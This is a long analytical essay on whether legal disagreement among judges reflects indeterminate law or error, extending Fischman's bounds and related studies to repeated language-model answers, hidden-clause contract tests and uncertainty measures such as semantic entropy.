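The maximum is less far-fetched than it may seem, because Fischman points out that the parties tend to settle the strongest and weakest claims. If the remaining claims all have about the same chance of success, the judges may have no common ranking of them, even though they would agree on how to rank disputes in general.

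Overall rates can also hide disagreement. Suppose two judges each grant half of all asylum claims, and the claims come equally from two countries. One judge grants 80% of the claims from the first country and 20% from the second, and the other judge does the reverse. The minimum inconsistency implied by their overall rates is zero. But their rates differ by 60 percentage points within each country, so they must disagree on at least 60% of the claims.

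Fischman suggests dividing the cases in this way to narrow the limits. Copus and Hübert (2025), in *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, use machine learning to find disagreements that standard methods miss. They estimate that at least 38% of cases in the federal appeals court for the west coast could come out differently depending only on which panel heard them.

### The trade-off between indeterminacy and error

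Suppose that in the seven-judge court the law requires granting 25% of claims, requires denying 65% and leaves the other 10% open. A judge who never errs would then grant between 25% and 35% of claims. The judge who grants only 10% must have wrongly denied at least 15% of all claims, and the judge who grants 60% must have wrongly granted at least 25% of all claims. The judges who grant 25%, 30% and 35% could all be right every time. Averaged over the seven judges, the error rate is at least (15 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 15 + 25)/7, or 8.6%.

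In general, let a be the proportion of cases in which the law requires a grant, and d the proportion it leaves open. A judge who grants a proportion p of claims has an error rate of at least

max(a − p, 0) + max(p − a − d, 0).

The first part counts the grants that are missing and the second counts the grants in excess. Averaging this over the judges, with more weight on those who decide more cases, gives the minimum error for the court. Nobody knows a, so Fischman tries every possible value and keeps the one that gives the lowest average. The result is the smallest error rate compatible with a given amount of indeterminacy. Applying the formula to the seven judges gives these figures:

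| Cases the law leaves open | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

Fischman plots such figures as an "indeterminacy-error curve." Combinations below the curve are impossible, and the judges' decision rates are consistent with any combination on or above it, up to a maximum error rate discussed later.

Dworkin thought that practically every case has a right answer, which puts him in the top row. The minimum in that row is 12.9%, which occurs if the law requires a grant in exactly 30% of cases, the rate of the median judge. Skeptics such as Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 described law as prophecies of what the courts will do, are at the opposite end. If law is only that, judges can't get it wrong. The judges who grant 10% and 60% would disagree on at least half of the cases, and both must be right every time,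 so at least half must be open. Hart would be somewhere in between.

The first ten percentage points of indeterminacy reduce the minimum error by 4.3 points, but the last ten reduce it by only 1.4. The reduction shrinks because a little indeterminacy accounts for part of the disagreement between most of the judges, but once the law leaves 40% of cases open, the only disagreement left to account for comes from an extreme judge.

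The curve gives only the minimum error rate, which here is 12.9%. If every case has a right answer, the rate could be as high as 87.1%. This would happen if the right answer in every case were the opposite of the one that produces the minimum, because the 87.1% of decisions counted as correct would then be errors. Fischman considers such high rates implausible in most courts, but says they could occur where the law is out of date or the legal system is dysfunctional or unjust.

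The curve is still useful because it shows that if every case has a right answer, these seven judges must be wrong at least a tenth of the time. Fischman reaches this conclusion without deciding the correct result in any individual case. Allen (2015) questions whether the quantities make sense, arguing in *Empirical Doctrine* that measuring determinacy requires standards of correctness that are at odds with how law works.

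### Asylum claims in New York

Fischman applies the method to asylum, which the United States grants to people with a "well-founded fear of persecution" in their home country on grounds such as religion or political opinion. A single immigration judge decides each claim, and the court mostly assigns the cases at random.

He wanted every judge to have a comparable mix of cases, so he used only claims that Chinese applicants brought in the New York immigration court in 2003. He left out claims that people first raised in deportation proceedings, because many of those applicants were in detention and the court may not have assigned their cases randomly. He counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as denials, since applicants were more likely to give up when they had a strict judge. These restrictions left 2,593 cases.

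The judges' grant rates were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%, so the disparity did not come from a few eccentric judges. Two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the cases.

If every case had one legally correct result, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If 20% of the cases were open, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. The judges could all have been right only if at least 84% of the cases were open.

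These figures come from a working draft, in which Fischman warned that he still had to correct how he calculated margins of error. He expected the results to change little, but the published figures may differ somewhat. The last figure is slightly lower than the 87-point gap between the most and least generous judges, probably because he adjusted for chance. Chance tends to exaggerate such gaps when each judge has decided only about a hundred cases.

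The disparity appears in more than one year's data. TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* covers 24,164 decisions by 34 New York judges on Chinese claims, with denial rates ranging from 7.3% to 92.8% across judges. TRAC's *Latest Data from Immigration Courts* later found that disparities had narrowed in ten of the fifteen districts that decide most asylum cases.

An asylum judge also has to decide whether the applicant is telling the truth, and some judges are much more skeptical than others. Fischman therefore uses "indeterminacy" and "error" here to cover factual questions as well as legal ones. Two judges could read the statute the same way and still disagree about whether to believe an applicant, so the 84% does not estimate how vague the statute is.

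The share of the disagreement that is error matters for policy. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, whose 2007 study found large disparities between asylum judges, proposed better training for immigration judges and closer review by appeals courts. Those reforms would probably reduce mistakes. But if the law leaves most of the cases open, as Stephen Legomsky believed of many of them, it is less clear why an appeals court's choice should be better than the immigration judge's.

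### Why judges disagree

The curve can't show what caused a disagreement. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen 2025) gives one likely cause in the federal appeals courts. Across about 640,000 decisions, it finds that the political makeup of the panel is associated with the outcome in types of cases that make up about 90% of the total. An association can hold throughout a category even if changing the panel would reverse only a few of its decisions, so the finding doesn't mean that 90% of cases would come out differently before another panel.

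Experiments can give several judges the same case and vary one feature at a time. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 31 federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision, as well as legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two versions of the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

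The experiment split only 31 judges among four versions of the case, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the precedent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, later gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. That experiment also found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, though this time sympathy had no effect either.

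In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes case to GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and the defendant's characteristics did not. Law students had responded the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. GPT-4o seems more faithful to the law than the judges were on this test. But a judge may have good legal reasons not to follow a weak precedent, so the model's decisions were not necessarily correct.

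### Applying the method to models

Fischman's limits are wide because nobody can observe how several judges would decide the same real case. Surveys and experiments come closest, but a judge answering a questionnaire hears no advocates and affects no real parties. Anyone can ask a language model the same question repeatedly, as in the test summarized by the National Law Review, which repeated a question 1,000 times.

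Suppose someone asks a model 100 legal questions, 20 times each, and each question has two possible answers. The model is unanimous on 80 of the questions, splits 14 to 6 on ten and splits 10 to 10 on the other ten. (The numbers are invented.) If a question with a 14 to 6 split has a right answer, either 6 or 14 of the model's answers are wrong, so at least 6 are. On a question with a 10 to 10 split, exactly 10 are wrong. The minimum error is the total of these minorities:

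| Assumption about the law | Answers that must be wrong, out of 2,000 | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions have right answers | 160 | 8% |
| The ten questions split 10 to 10 are open | 60 | 3% |
| All twenty divided questions are open | 0 | 0% |

This is the same trade-off as in the seven-judge court, but the calculation uses each question separately instead of overall rates. Suppose the model found for the plaintiff on exactly 50 questions in every round of 100. The rounds would have identical decision rates, so Fischman's formula for judges would give a minimum error of zero, even though at least 160 answers must be wrong if every question has a right answer. Using each question separately also gives an exact figure for inconsistency instead of a range. Two different runs on a randomly chosen question disagree 9.7% of the time.

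The figures in the last two rows depend on the assumption that the open questions are the ones that divided the model. If the law instead left ten of the unanimous questions open, the minimum error would still be 8%. Treating the most divided questions as the open ones therefore favors the model.

If all 500 questions in the test had right answers, the same reasoning gives a minimum error rate for the models. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 53 questions, and on each of those between one and ten of its 20 answers were in the minority, so its minimum error rate is somewhere between 0.5% and 5.3%. Gemini 1.5 was unstable on 252 questions, so its minimum is somewhere between 2.5% and 25.2%.

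These minimums can be far below the true error rate. Claude disagreed with the courts' decisions about 47% of the time, although the courts were not necessarily right. Nearly all of those disagreements were on questions where Claude never or rarely changed its answer.

Comparing these minimums with the judges' own doesn't show that Claude is the better judge, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases in which one of the three judges had dissented. If every case had a right answer, at least a third of the judges' votes were wrong, so this selection guaranteed the judges a high minimum. Whether Claude had contradicted itself on a case played no part in the choice.

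### Agreement without correctness

Fischman describes a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. Their inconsistency is zero and their error rate is 100%. The court then appoints a third judge who decides every case correctly. Two of the three pairs of judges now disagree on every case, so inconsistency rises to 67%, while the error rate falls to 67%. Anyone who judged the court by its consistency would think the appointment was a mistake.

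The same thing can happen to a law firm whose two research tools both apply a repealed rule. If the firm adds a third tool that accounts for the repeal, its lawyers will start to see conflicting answers, but they will be better off.

In the invented test, the 80 unanimous questions add nothing to the minimum error, but the model could be wrong about any of them. If all 100 questions have right answers, the error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 92%. To narrow that range, someone has to check the unanimous answers against the law. If a specialist found that 12 of the 80 were wrong, the minimum error would rise from 8% to 20%.

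Agreement, at least among judges, arguably does show what the law is. The legal philosopher Brian Bix offers the justification that if law is a matter of social fact, a consensus among judges about how to decide a case makes that outcome the law. Fischman suggests that researchers could adopt this as an extra assumption, provided that the judges are representative of the whole legal community. The assumption would greatly reduce the maximum error. In the invented test, all 80 unanimous answers would be correct, and the error rate would be between 8% and 12%.

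The argument is much weaker for models. Judges' decisions bind people and create precedent, so a view that all judges share is hard to separate from the law itself. No legal system gives a language model's answers that authority. Agreement among 20 runs is therefore at most evidence of what judges would say, and its value depends on how well the model predicts their decisions.

Consistency doesn't show that the law requires the answer, either. If a bylaw allows a fine between $50 and $100, a model that recommends $75 on every run is consistent and makes no error, but the bylaw would equally allow $60. Singer suggested that whole courts also give consistent answers that the law doesn't require, and so did many of the legal realists, an earlier American school of skeptics.

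### Models as witnesses

Agreement is more convincing when it comes from independent sources. Suppose three models each answer 80% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly and make their mistakes independently. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2%, and that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right more than 98% of the time.

Suppose instead that the models learned from much the same text, which is misleading on 15% of the questions, so all three get those wrong. On the other questions they make unrelated mistakes, just often enough that each model is still 80% accurate overall. All three are then right on about 71% of the questions and wrong on about 15%. When they agree, they are right about 83% of the time, hardly better than a single model.

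Nobody knows which of these invented cases better describes current models on legal questions. But the leading models are trained on many of the same statutes, court opinions and web pages, so their mistakes are probably related. Shared training data is one possible reason the three models in the 500-question test agreed with one another more often than with the courts.

Repeated runs of one model are even less independent, since they share all their training. Running the model 1,000 times instead of 20 shows more precisely how it tends to answer, but gives no new evidence about whether its training was right.

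Judges are not fully independent either. They attend similar law schools and read the same precedents, and the members of an appeals panel discuss a case before they vote. Fischman notes that norms of consensus influence such panels, so a unanimous decision may hide a judge who would have decided differently alone. A dissent is therefore stronger evidence of disagreement than a unanimous vote is of agreement. Runs of a model in separate chats don't influence one another, so their unanimity can't be a result of pressure to agree, though it could be a result of their common training.

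## Whether indeterminacy can be measured from decisions

Fischman's method divides cases into three groups: those in which the law requires a grant, those in which it requires a denial, and those it leaves open. He never has to say which group a particular case belongs to, but he assumes the groups exist. Allen thinks nobody could find out how large the groups are by studying decisions.

### Allen's objection

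Allen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can measure how predictable judges' decisions are and how judges use statutes and precedents.
2. A case is determinate only if the legal authorities justify a single result. Judges may decide predictably for other reasons, so predictability does not show that a case is determinate.
3. To measure determinacy, a researcher therefore needs a standard for telling which results the authorities justify.
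4. Legal practice leaves any such standard open to argument, so a researcher who adopts one departs from the practice under study.
5. Therefore nobody can measure determinacy from decisions.

The third premise follows from the usual definitions. Solum, for example, defines determinacy by the results that a judge can reconcile with the legal materials, so someone has to decide which results those are. The fourth premise is the controversial one. Allen writes that the necessary standards would "violate fundamental conceptual and normative aspects of the legal institution."

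To classify the appeal in the Colorado records case as open rather than settled, a researcher has to decide that Judge Tacha's opinion and Judge Aldisert's dissent are both legally acceptable. If she decides this herself, she is doing a judge's job. She could ask five law professors to vote, but then she would be treating their majority as final. No court would do that, and a lawyer could always argue that the professors had misread the precedents.

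Some scholars have proposed measuring how indeterminate a field of law is by how often its appellate judges dissent. Allen thinks this would measure only how often judges openly disagree. Experiments on judges have the same limitation. In the simulated war crimes appeal, researchers learned that federal judges ignored a weak precedent, but not whether the precedent required a particular result.

Allen was responding mainly to Schauer, who had repeatedly called the extent of indeterminacy an empirical question. She thinks the hope of measuring determinacy distracts researchers from other effects that legal reasoning may have on judges, though she does not object to empirical research itself. In *A New Realist Approach to Doctrinal Reasoning*, Allen (2019) suggests, for example, that reading and writing in legal forms might distance judges from their usual outlook, much as an unfamiliar posture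 can change how an actor feels. She admits she has no evidence for this yet.

In the same essay, Allen accepts that the authorities can justify more than one outcome in many litigated cases. She can accept this and still deny that anyone can measure indeterminacy, because a lawyer can argue, case by case, that both sides have a sound legal position. She holds that counting decisions cannot replace that argument.

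### The objection applied to language models

Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that having a language model supply the readings does not escape the problem, because someone still has to write the prompt. Even if a model could closely match how ordinary people understand legal words, which they are willing to assume, someone would have to choose how much context to include, and that choice can decide the case.

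Their best example is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against someone "because of" sex, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that it does, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not have fired a woman for the same thing. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that hardly anyone in 1964 would have read the statute that way. Both justices said they were following the ordinary meaning of the words, but they disagreed about whether the attitudes of 1964 help show what the words meant.

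Suppose a model finds for the employee 20 times out of 20 when the prompt contains only the statute, and for the employer 20 times out of 20 when the prompt also describes attitudes in 1964. Each set of answers would be consistent, but neither would show which prompt a court should use. If every judge had to use the same model and the same prompt, their readings would probably become more consistent. But Pruss and Allen point out that whoever designed the prompt and the model would then be making the choices.

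Pruss and Allen make a similar complaint about a study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, who asked GPT how many people would call various objects vehicles. Engel and McAdams tried several prompts and compared the answers with a survey of about 2,800 people. Pruss and Allen object that Engel and McAdams picked the result they considered correct and then adjusted the prompt to reproduce it.

People also calibrate thermometers this way, so the procedure is not wrong in itself, but a survey may be the wrong standard. Pruss and Allen think it is, because judges who look for ordinary meaning ask what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable involves a value judgment. They add that a judge who simply adopted a poll's result would be failing to do her job, as she would if she tossed a coin.

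In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) distinguish a reliability gap, where small changes to a prompt or a model can reverse the answer, from an epistemic gap, where even a perfectly stable method may measure the wrong thing. A survey about the temperature of the sun could produce very consistent figures, but it would measure public opinion. To show that a model's stable answers are correct, a researcher has to compare them with an independent benchmark.

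In a footnote, they go further and assert that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning." If that is true, no experiment could show that a model reads law correctly. In the main text, they claim only that nobody has yet validated the method in a principled way, not that doing so is impossible. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because people agree more about what would count as a right answer to some legal questions than to others.

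### Do the bounds escape the objection?

Fischman's indeterminacy-error curve depends only on the assumption that the law cannot require two opposite results in the same case, not on any standard of correctness. Allen has no obvious reason to reject that assumption.

Suppose two judges decide the same 100 cases and disagree on 30 of them. Without deciding any of the cases herself, a researcher can conclude that some cases have no right answer or that at least one judge made a mistake. But she cannot tell how many cases have no right answer.

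To narrow it down, she would need to know something about error. If she knew that each judge was wrong in at most five cases, then mistakes could explain at most ten of the disagreements, and at least 20 cases would have to be open. But to establish that limit, she would have to know which decisions were mistakes, which would require a standard of correctness. The bounds are therefore compatible with Allen's conclusion. They show that decisions can reveal something about indeterminacy and error together, even if not the amount of either.

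Surden instead describes an ideal type of fully determinate decision-making and asks how closely a real area of law resembles it. This comparison can be used to rank areas of law by determinacy, with income tax well above free speech, without grading individual decisions. It does not produce a percentage of open cases, and the ranking depends on accepting his account of what makes decisions determinate.

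### Does agreement among lawyers show what the law is?

Another reply extends Bix's argument about consensus among judges to lawyers in general. It relies on legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends on social facts, such as which rules officials accept. If nearly all competent lawyers give the same answer, their agreement is evidence that the answer is correct, so the researcher can take her standard of correctness from legal practice.

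She has to define "competent" without referring to correct answers, or the argument becomes circular. She could use professional qualifications and years of experience. She also needs a reasonably large sample, since a group of 20 lawyers, like 20 runs of a model, can be unanimous by chance.

A more serious difficulty is that courts sometimes reject a consensus. In *Bostock*, Justice Kavanaugh, who also dissented, pointed out that the first ten federal appeals courts to consider whether the Act covered sexual orientation had all held that it did not, and that all 30 judges had agreed. If their consensus was the law, the Supreme Court changed the law in 2020. But the majority saw itself as applying what the statute had meant since 1964, in which case all 30 judges had been wrong. A researcher who surveyed judges in the 1990s would have recorded the question as settled, and whether she was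 right depends on which account is true. Legal philosophers disagree about that, much as one would expect from Allen's fourth premise.

The reply is much stronger for easy cases. Any qualified lawyer would say that Ben's afternoon at the beach did not violate the Sherman Act, whether lawyers' agreement constitutes the law or merely reflects it. Anyone who thinks the point is arguable should be able to give an argument. Near-unanimity among lawyers is therefore good evidence that a routine question is settled, but weaker evidence about questions that people litigate to the highest court. Allen's objection is strongest for litigated cases, which researchers also use most often to test models.

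### Hiding a term that the parties had agreed

Arbel and Hoffman tried to create a ground truth. They took signed contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would resolve. They then asked readers to predict the answer from the rest of the contract. Courts face a similar task when something happens that a contract's terms do not cover.

The main experiment used three contracts from recent lawsuits, with disputes that the researchers invented:

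- A booking agency arranged a concert for a rapper, who canceled after a fall. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.
- An injured worker hired a law firm and the next day accepted a $60,000 settlement without consulting it. The hidden clause entitled the firm to its full percentage.
- A drinks company told its supplier that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for stock that it held because of an order or a forecast.

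Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, the 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and six leading models 88%. The difference between the public and the lawyers and judges was not statistically significant.

The concert contract shows most clearly how readers can mistake their own limits for a gap in the text. Only 32% of the public answered correctly, barely better than chance, while the leading models scored above 90%. Under a separate section of the contract, canceling did not affect the agency's right to commission. That section did not specify the amount or mention negligence, but it strongly supported the right answer. Someone who saw only the public's answers could easily have concluded that the contract left the matter open. In Choi's terms, many of these readers had a problem of information,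 not determinacy.

The bottle contract shows the opposite danger, which is treating the models' agreement as a sign of correctness. The lawyers did worse than the public on it. Most of those who got it wrong thought that the customer had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which is probably the usual arrangement in the industry. The models made a similar mistake on a follow-up question about price. Of their 120 runs, 84 answered the first question correctly, but none of those 84 then gave the right price. In 81 of them, the models gave the same wrong price, apparently because it appeared prominently elsewhere in the contract.

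### Reading the contract or knowing the type

A model could predict a hidden clause without using the rest of the contract, because most contracts of that kind contain a similar clause. Arbel and Hoffman ran several checks for this. In one, they rewrote the contracts to favor the other party. In another, they told the models that the contract was missing and gave them only its title and the dispute. They also repeated the main test on 119 more commercial contracts, nearly all filed with the US securities regulator in 2025 or 2026.

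| What the models had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts | 88% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favor the other party | 60% |
| Only the title and the dispute | 68% |
| The 119 further contracts | 87% |
| Those whose hidden clause followed the usual rule | 94% |
| Those whose hidden clause reversed the usual rule | 60% |

Much of the models' success therefore came from general knowledge. They beat chance by 63 percentage points with the original contracts and by 43 without them. This fits the researchers' estimate that about two-thirds of the success came from expectations about such deals and one-third from the particular text. The effect of withholding the text varied widely between contracts. Accuracy did not fall when the law firm's contract or the bottle contract was withheld, but it fell almost to chance for the concert contract.

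In a further test on 145 contracts, the models had to say which side should win and try to reconstruct the hidden clause. GPT-5.6 graded their reconstructions as correct 53% of the time when they had only the description of the dispute and 61% of the time when they also had the contract. On the disputes that were hardest without the contract, showing it to the models raised their accuracy in naming the winner from 26% to 49%, which is still no better than chance with two possible answers. This finding is tentative because the researchers identified the hard disputes after seeing the results.

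Memorization is unlikely to explain the results on the 119 contracts. Two of the models had finished training before 112 of the contracts were filed, and they did just as well on those as on the rest.

The last two rows of the table matter most for anyone who wants to use models to detect unsettled questions. The figures are approximate because a model classified the clauses as usual or unusual. They imply that fewer than a fifth of the clauses were unusual, and that the models were wrong about 40% of the time on those. Arbel and Hoffman note that 60% accuracy is still higher than any human group achieved, but no people read these 119 contracts, and lawyers scored 59% on the original three.

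The models also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation in errors between pairs of models averaged 0.54, and all six models failed on the same five contracts. Each of these contracts had a clause that reversed a conventional rule. One clause let a company that had licensed some rights transfer them to anyone without asking the owner.

Even though the models made such similar errors, unanimity was a very good sign of a correct answer on this test. All six models chose the right answer on 87 contracts and the same wrong answer on only two, so when they all agreed they were right about 98% of the time. This rate depends on the mix of contracts. Unanimous mistakes would probably be far more common in a collection made up mostly of unusual deals.

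### Where the parties wrote nothing

In all of these contracts, the parties had agreed on a term and written it down. But parties sometimes leave a real gap because they could not agree on a term, and Arbel and Hoffman accept that in such cases there is no shared intention to recover. A model would still predict a clause, and several models might well predict the same one, because similar contracts usually contain it.

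Hidden clauses may also be easier to predict than missing ones, because parties who write a term often refer to it elsewhere, as they did in the concert contract. However, parties may leave out a term because it seems too obvious to write. Arbel and Hoffman think the bias could go either way, but they acknowledge that the gaps that reach court may be unusually difficult.

The law also does not always give the parties what they would have written. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, courts should supply a term that is "reasonable in the circumstances." Where the parties never agreed on anything, courts should look to community standards of fairness. A perfect prediction of the parties' wishes would be relevant to such a decision but would not settle it.

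Even a written clause may not decide the case. The clause hidden in the law firm's contract barred the client from settling without the firm's consent. American rules of professional conduct leave the decision to settle to the client, so a court might refuse to enforce it. A model could reproduce the clause word for word and still be wrong about whether the client owed the money.

Arbel and Hoffman also needed some legal judgment to write the answer key. For the bottle contract, they accepted the answer that the customer had to pay because the supplier had relied on a projection, and rejected the answer that the customer had to pay because the supplier had held the bottles for a long time. But the hidden clause also allowed the supplier to charge for stock held for more than three months, and the supplier had held these bottles for several months. Arbel and Hoffman give reasons for preferring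 their answer and concede that the other is tempting. Allen could fairly say that they had to interpret the clause before they could grade other interpretations of it.

The experiment does show that the footnote in Grimmelmann and colleagues is too sweeping, because a researcher can test readers against the ground truth of what two companies signed. But contract law is unusually suitable for this, because most lawyers agree that its main aim is to carry out the parties' intentions. Lawyers have no comparable agreement about what courts should look for in the First Amendment, so hiding some of its words and having a model restore them would not show how a court should decide the Colorado case.

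### A court's decision as the answer key

Most tests of legal prediction use the court's decision as the right answer. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) explains that this can be misleading because some labels are indeterminate. In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to an example, such as "violation" or "no violation." It is indeterminate if somebody's intervention makes it impossible to know what the outcome would otherwise have been. This happens when two parties settle before the court rules, or when the loser accepts a judgment that a higher court might have reversed.

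The researchers demonstrate the problem with the European Court of Human Rights. Panels of seven judges, called Chambers, decide most of its cases. A few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which can reach a different result. The data contained 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases on the right to a fair trial. The researchers wanted to predict what the Grand Chamber would decide, so they had to decide how to treat the thousands of cases it had never heard.

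The study compared nine methods of preparing training data from the decisions. One treated the Chamber's decision as correct, and another discarded the Chamber cases. A third recorded a violation if at least one of the seven judges had voted for it, and a fourth kept only the unanimous decisions. The study then trained the same type of model on each resulting dataset. For one ordinary case, with the facts and law unchanged, the average predicted score for a violation was 0.93 under the third method and 0.02 under the fourth.

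Two things limit what this experiment can prove. The researchers illustrate the largest differences with only two cases, so it is unclear how common they are. The models also predicted badly. Even the best method averaged only 23 on the Grand Chamber cases, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, and the test included just 34 of these cases. Even so, none of the nine methods is obviously right, and each relies on an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

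Steging and Zbiegień stress that label indeterminacy is different from legal indeterminacy. A dispute with an obvious legal answer has an indeterminate label if the parties settle it. The Colorado case has a known outcome in the Tenth Circuit, even if the law permitted either result, but no one knows how a different panel or the Supreme Court would have decided it.

This affects how to read the results of the 500-question test, in which the three models matched the courts' decisions about half the time. Those decisions all came from divided three-judge panels, so replacing one judge could have reversed many of them. Suppose that, on average, 70% of possible panels would favor the more likely winner in such a case. A model that always named the more likely winner would then match only about 70% of the actual decisions. The other 30% would look like errors, even though a legal reader could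 have avoided them only by luck.

Using only decisions of the highest court removes the uncertainty about appeals but not about whether the court was right. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the case files from one Supreme Court term and found that it decided 27 of 37 cases the way the Court did, an accuracy of 73% if the Court's decisions are the standard. But Unikowsky often found Claude's reasoning more persuasive than the Court's. As Grimmelmann and colleagues point out, he therefore cannot use the Court's decisions to show how accurate Claude is. The 73% is too low if Claude was right in some of the ten cases where they disagreed, and too high if both were wrong in some of the 27 where they agreed.

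## Tests that tell unsettled law from model noise

Researchers can't measure legal indeterminacy directly from a set of decisions, but when a model splits 12 to 8, they can investigate why by changing one thing at a time, such as the model, the wording or the precedents in the prompt, and checking whether the split persists. No single result will decide between unsettled law and model noise, though each should make one of them more likely.

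### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the usual machine-learning distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as an ambiguous question or people who label the same item differently, and it would remain however much the model learned. If a gambler suspects that a die is loaded, a few thousand rolls would remove that epistemic uncertainty, but he would still have aleatoric uncertainty about the next roll.

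The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty resembles Choi's between information and determinacy. The two kinds of uncertainty can produce the same probability, which makes it hard to use aleatoric uncertainty about a legal question as a measure of how unsettled the law is. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a lawyer would find for the plaintiff. The evidence available to the model may show that lawyers are evenly divided, in which case the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Or it may show that all lawyers agree but not which side they favor, in which case the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

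Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, uses human answers to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which here comes from real disagreement among people. The method counts a model's prediction as a few human votes, and estimates how many from answers that people have already given. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of lawyers will find for the plaintiff, and its prediction counts as five votes. If five real lawyers then all find for the defendant, the plaintiff has 3.5 of the ten votes, or 35%. As real votes accumulate, the epistemic uncertainty shrinks and the aleatoric uncertainty remains.

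Lail tried this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 predicted the results of 100 rolls of each die from descriptions that ranged from no information to strong hints. As the method used more actual rolls, up to ten per die, its estimate of the epistemic part fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while its estimate of the aleatoric part stayed at about 0.86, close to the true value of 0.892. GPT-5.6's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information, and 15 when the description gave strong hints and the predictions were almost exactly right.

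The results on real human disagreement are less conclusive. Lail used 3,113 sentence pairs, each classified by 100 people, to test how a researcher with a limited budget should choose which pairs to send to people. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs with the fewest human answers worked about as well.

Even a perfect version of this method would measure disagreement among lawyers rather than indeterminacy. Asking more general practitioners about an obscure tax provision will never remove their disagreement, so the method would classify it as aleatoric, even though they might resolve it in a minute by reading the regulation. Lawyers can also disagree because a question omits the date of the events, even if the law was clear both before and after a reform. Some causes of a changed answer, such as rounding on a busy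 server, fit neither category well. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the two-way division too crude for language models.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known way to measure how much a model's answers vary is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed to catch false answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. It works in three steps:

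1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten runs.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do when the question asks for the capital of France.
3. Calculate −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If 20 verdicts all favor the same party, the semantic entropy is zero. It is 0.20 for a 19 to 1 split, 0.67 for GPT-4o's 12 to 8 split on the Colorado question, and 0.69 for a 10 to 10 split, which is the maximum with two groups.

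Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can word one answer in many ways. Across 30 combinations of models and non-legal tasks, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording.

Grouping legal answers requires some legal judgment, however. Suppose one opinion upholds the Colorado statute to protect privacy, and another upholds it because nobody has a right to the records. These count as one answer if the researcher groups opinions by outcome but as two if she groups them by reasoning, so the same runs can have low or high semantic entropy.

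Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that any measure calculated from a model's answers reflects both the model's ignorance and the question's ambiguity. It proposes instead to list the plausible interpretations of the question before the model answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that measured uncertainty can also be low even when a question is ambiguous, because models often settle on one interpretation and repeat it.

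So a high semantic entropy on a legal question is a reason to investigate, and a low one is not a reason to stop.

### Does the model also waver on settled questions?

The experiment on 500 divided appeals had no settled questions for comparison, so the first step is to add some. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) provides 305 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one correct option and a documented legal basis. The paper reports the accuracy of 15 models, which ranged from 58% to 91%, but not their consistency. Putting each question to a model 20 times would measure that.

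Invented numbers can illustrate why the comparison matters. Suppose that 20% of the questions in a collection are unsettled. A model flips on a question if its repeated answers do not all favor the same side. Suppose that it flips on 60% of the unsettled questions and 15% of the settled ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it would flip on 120 of the 200 unsettled ones and 120 of the 800 settled ones. A flip therefore raises the probability that a question is unsettled from 20% to 50%.

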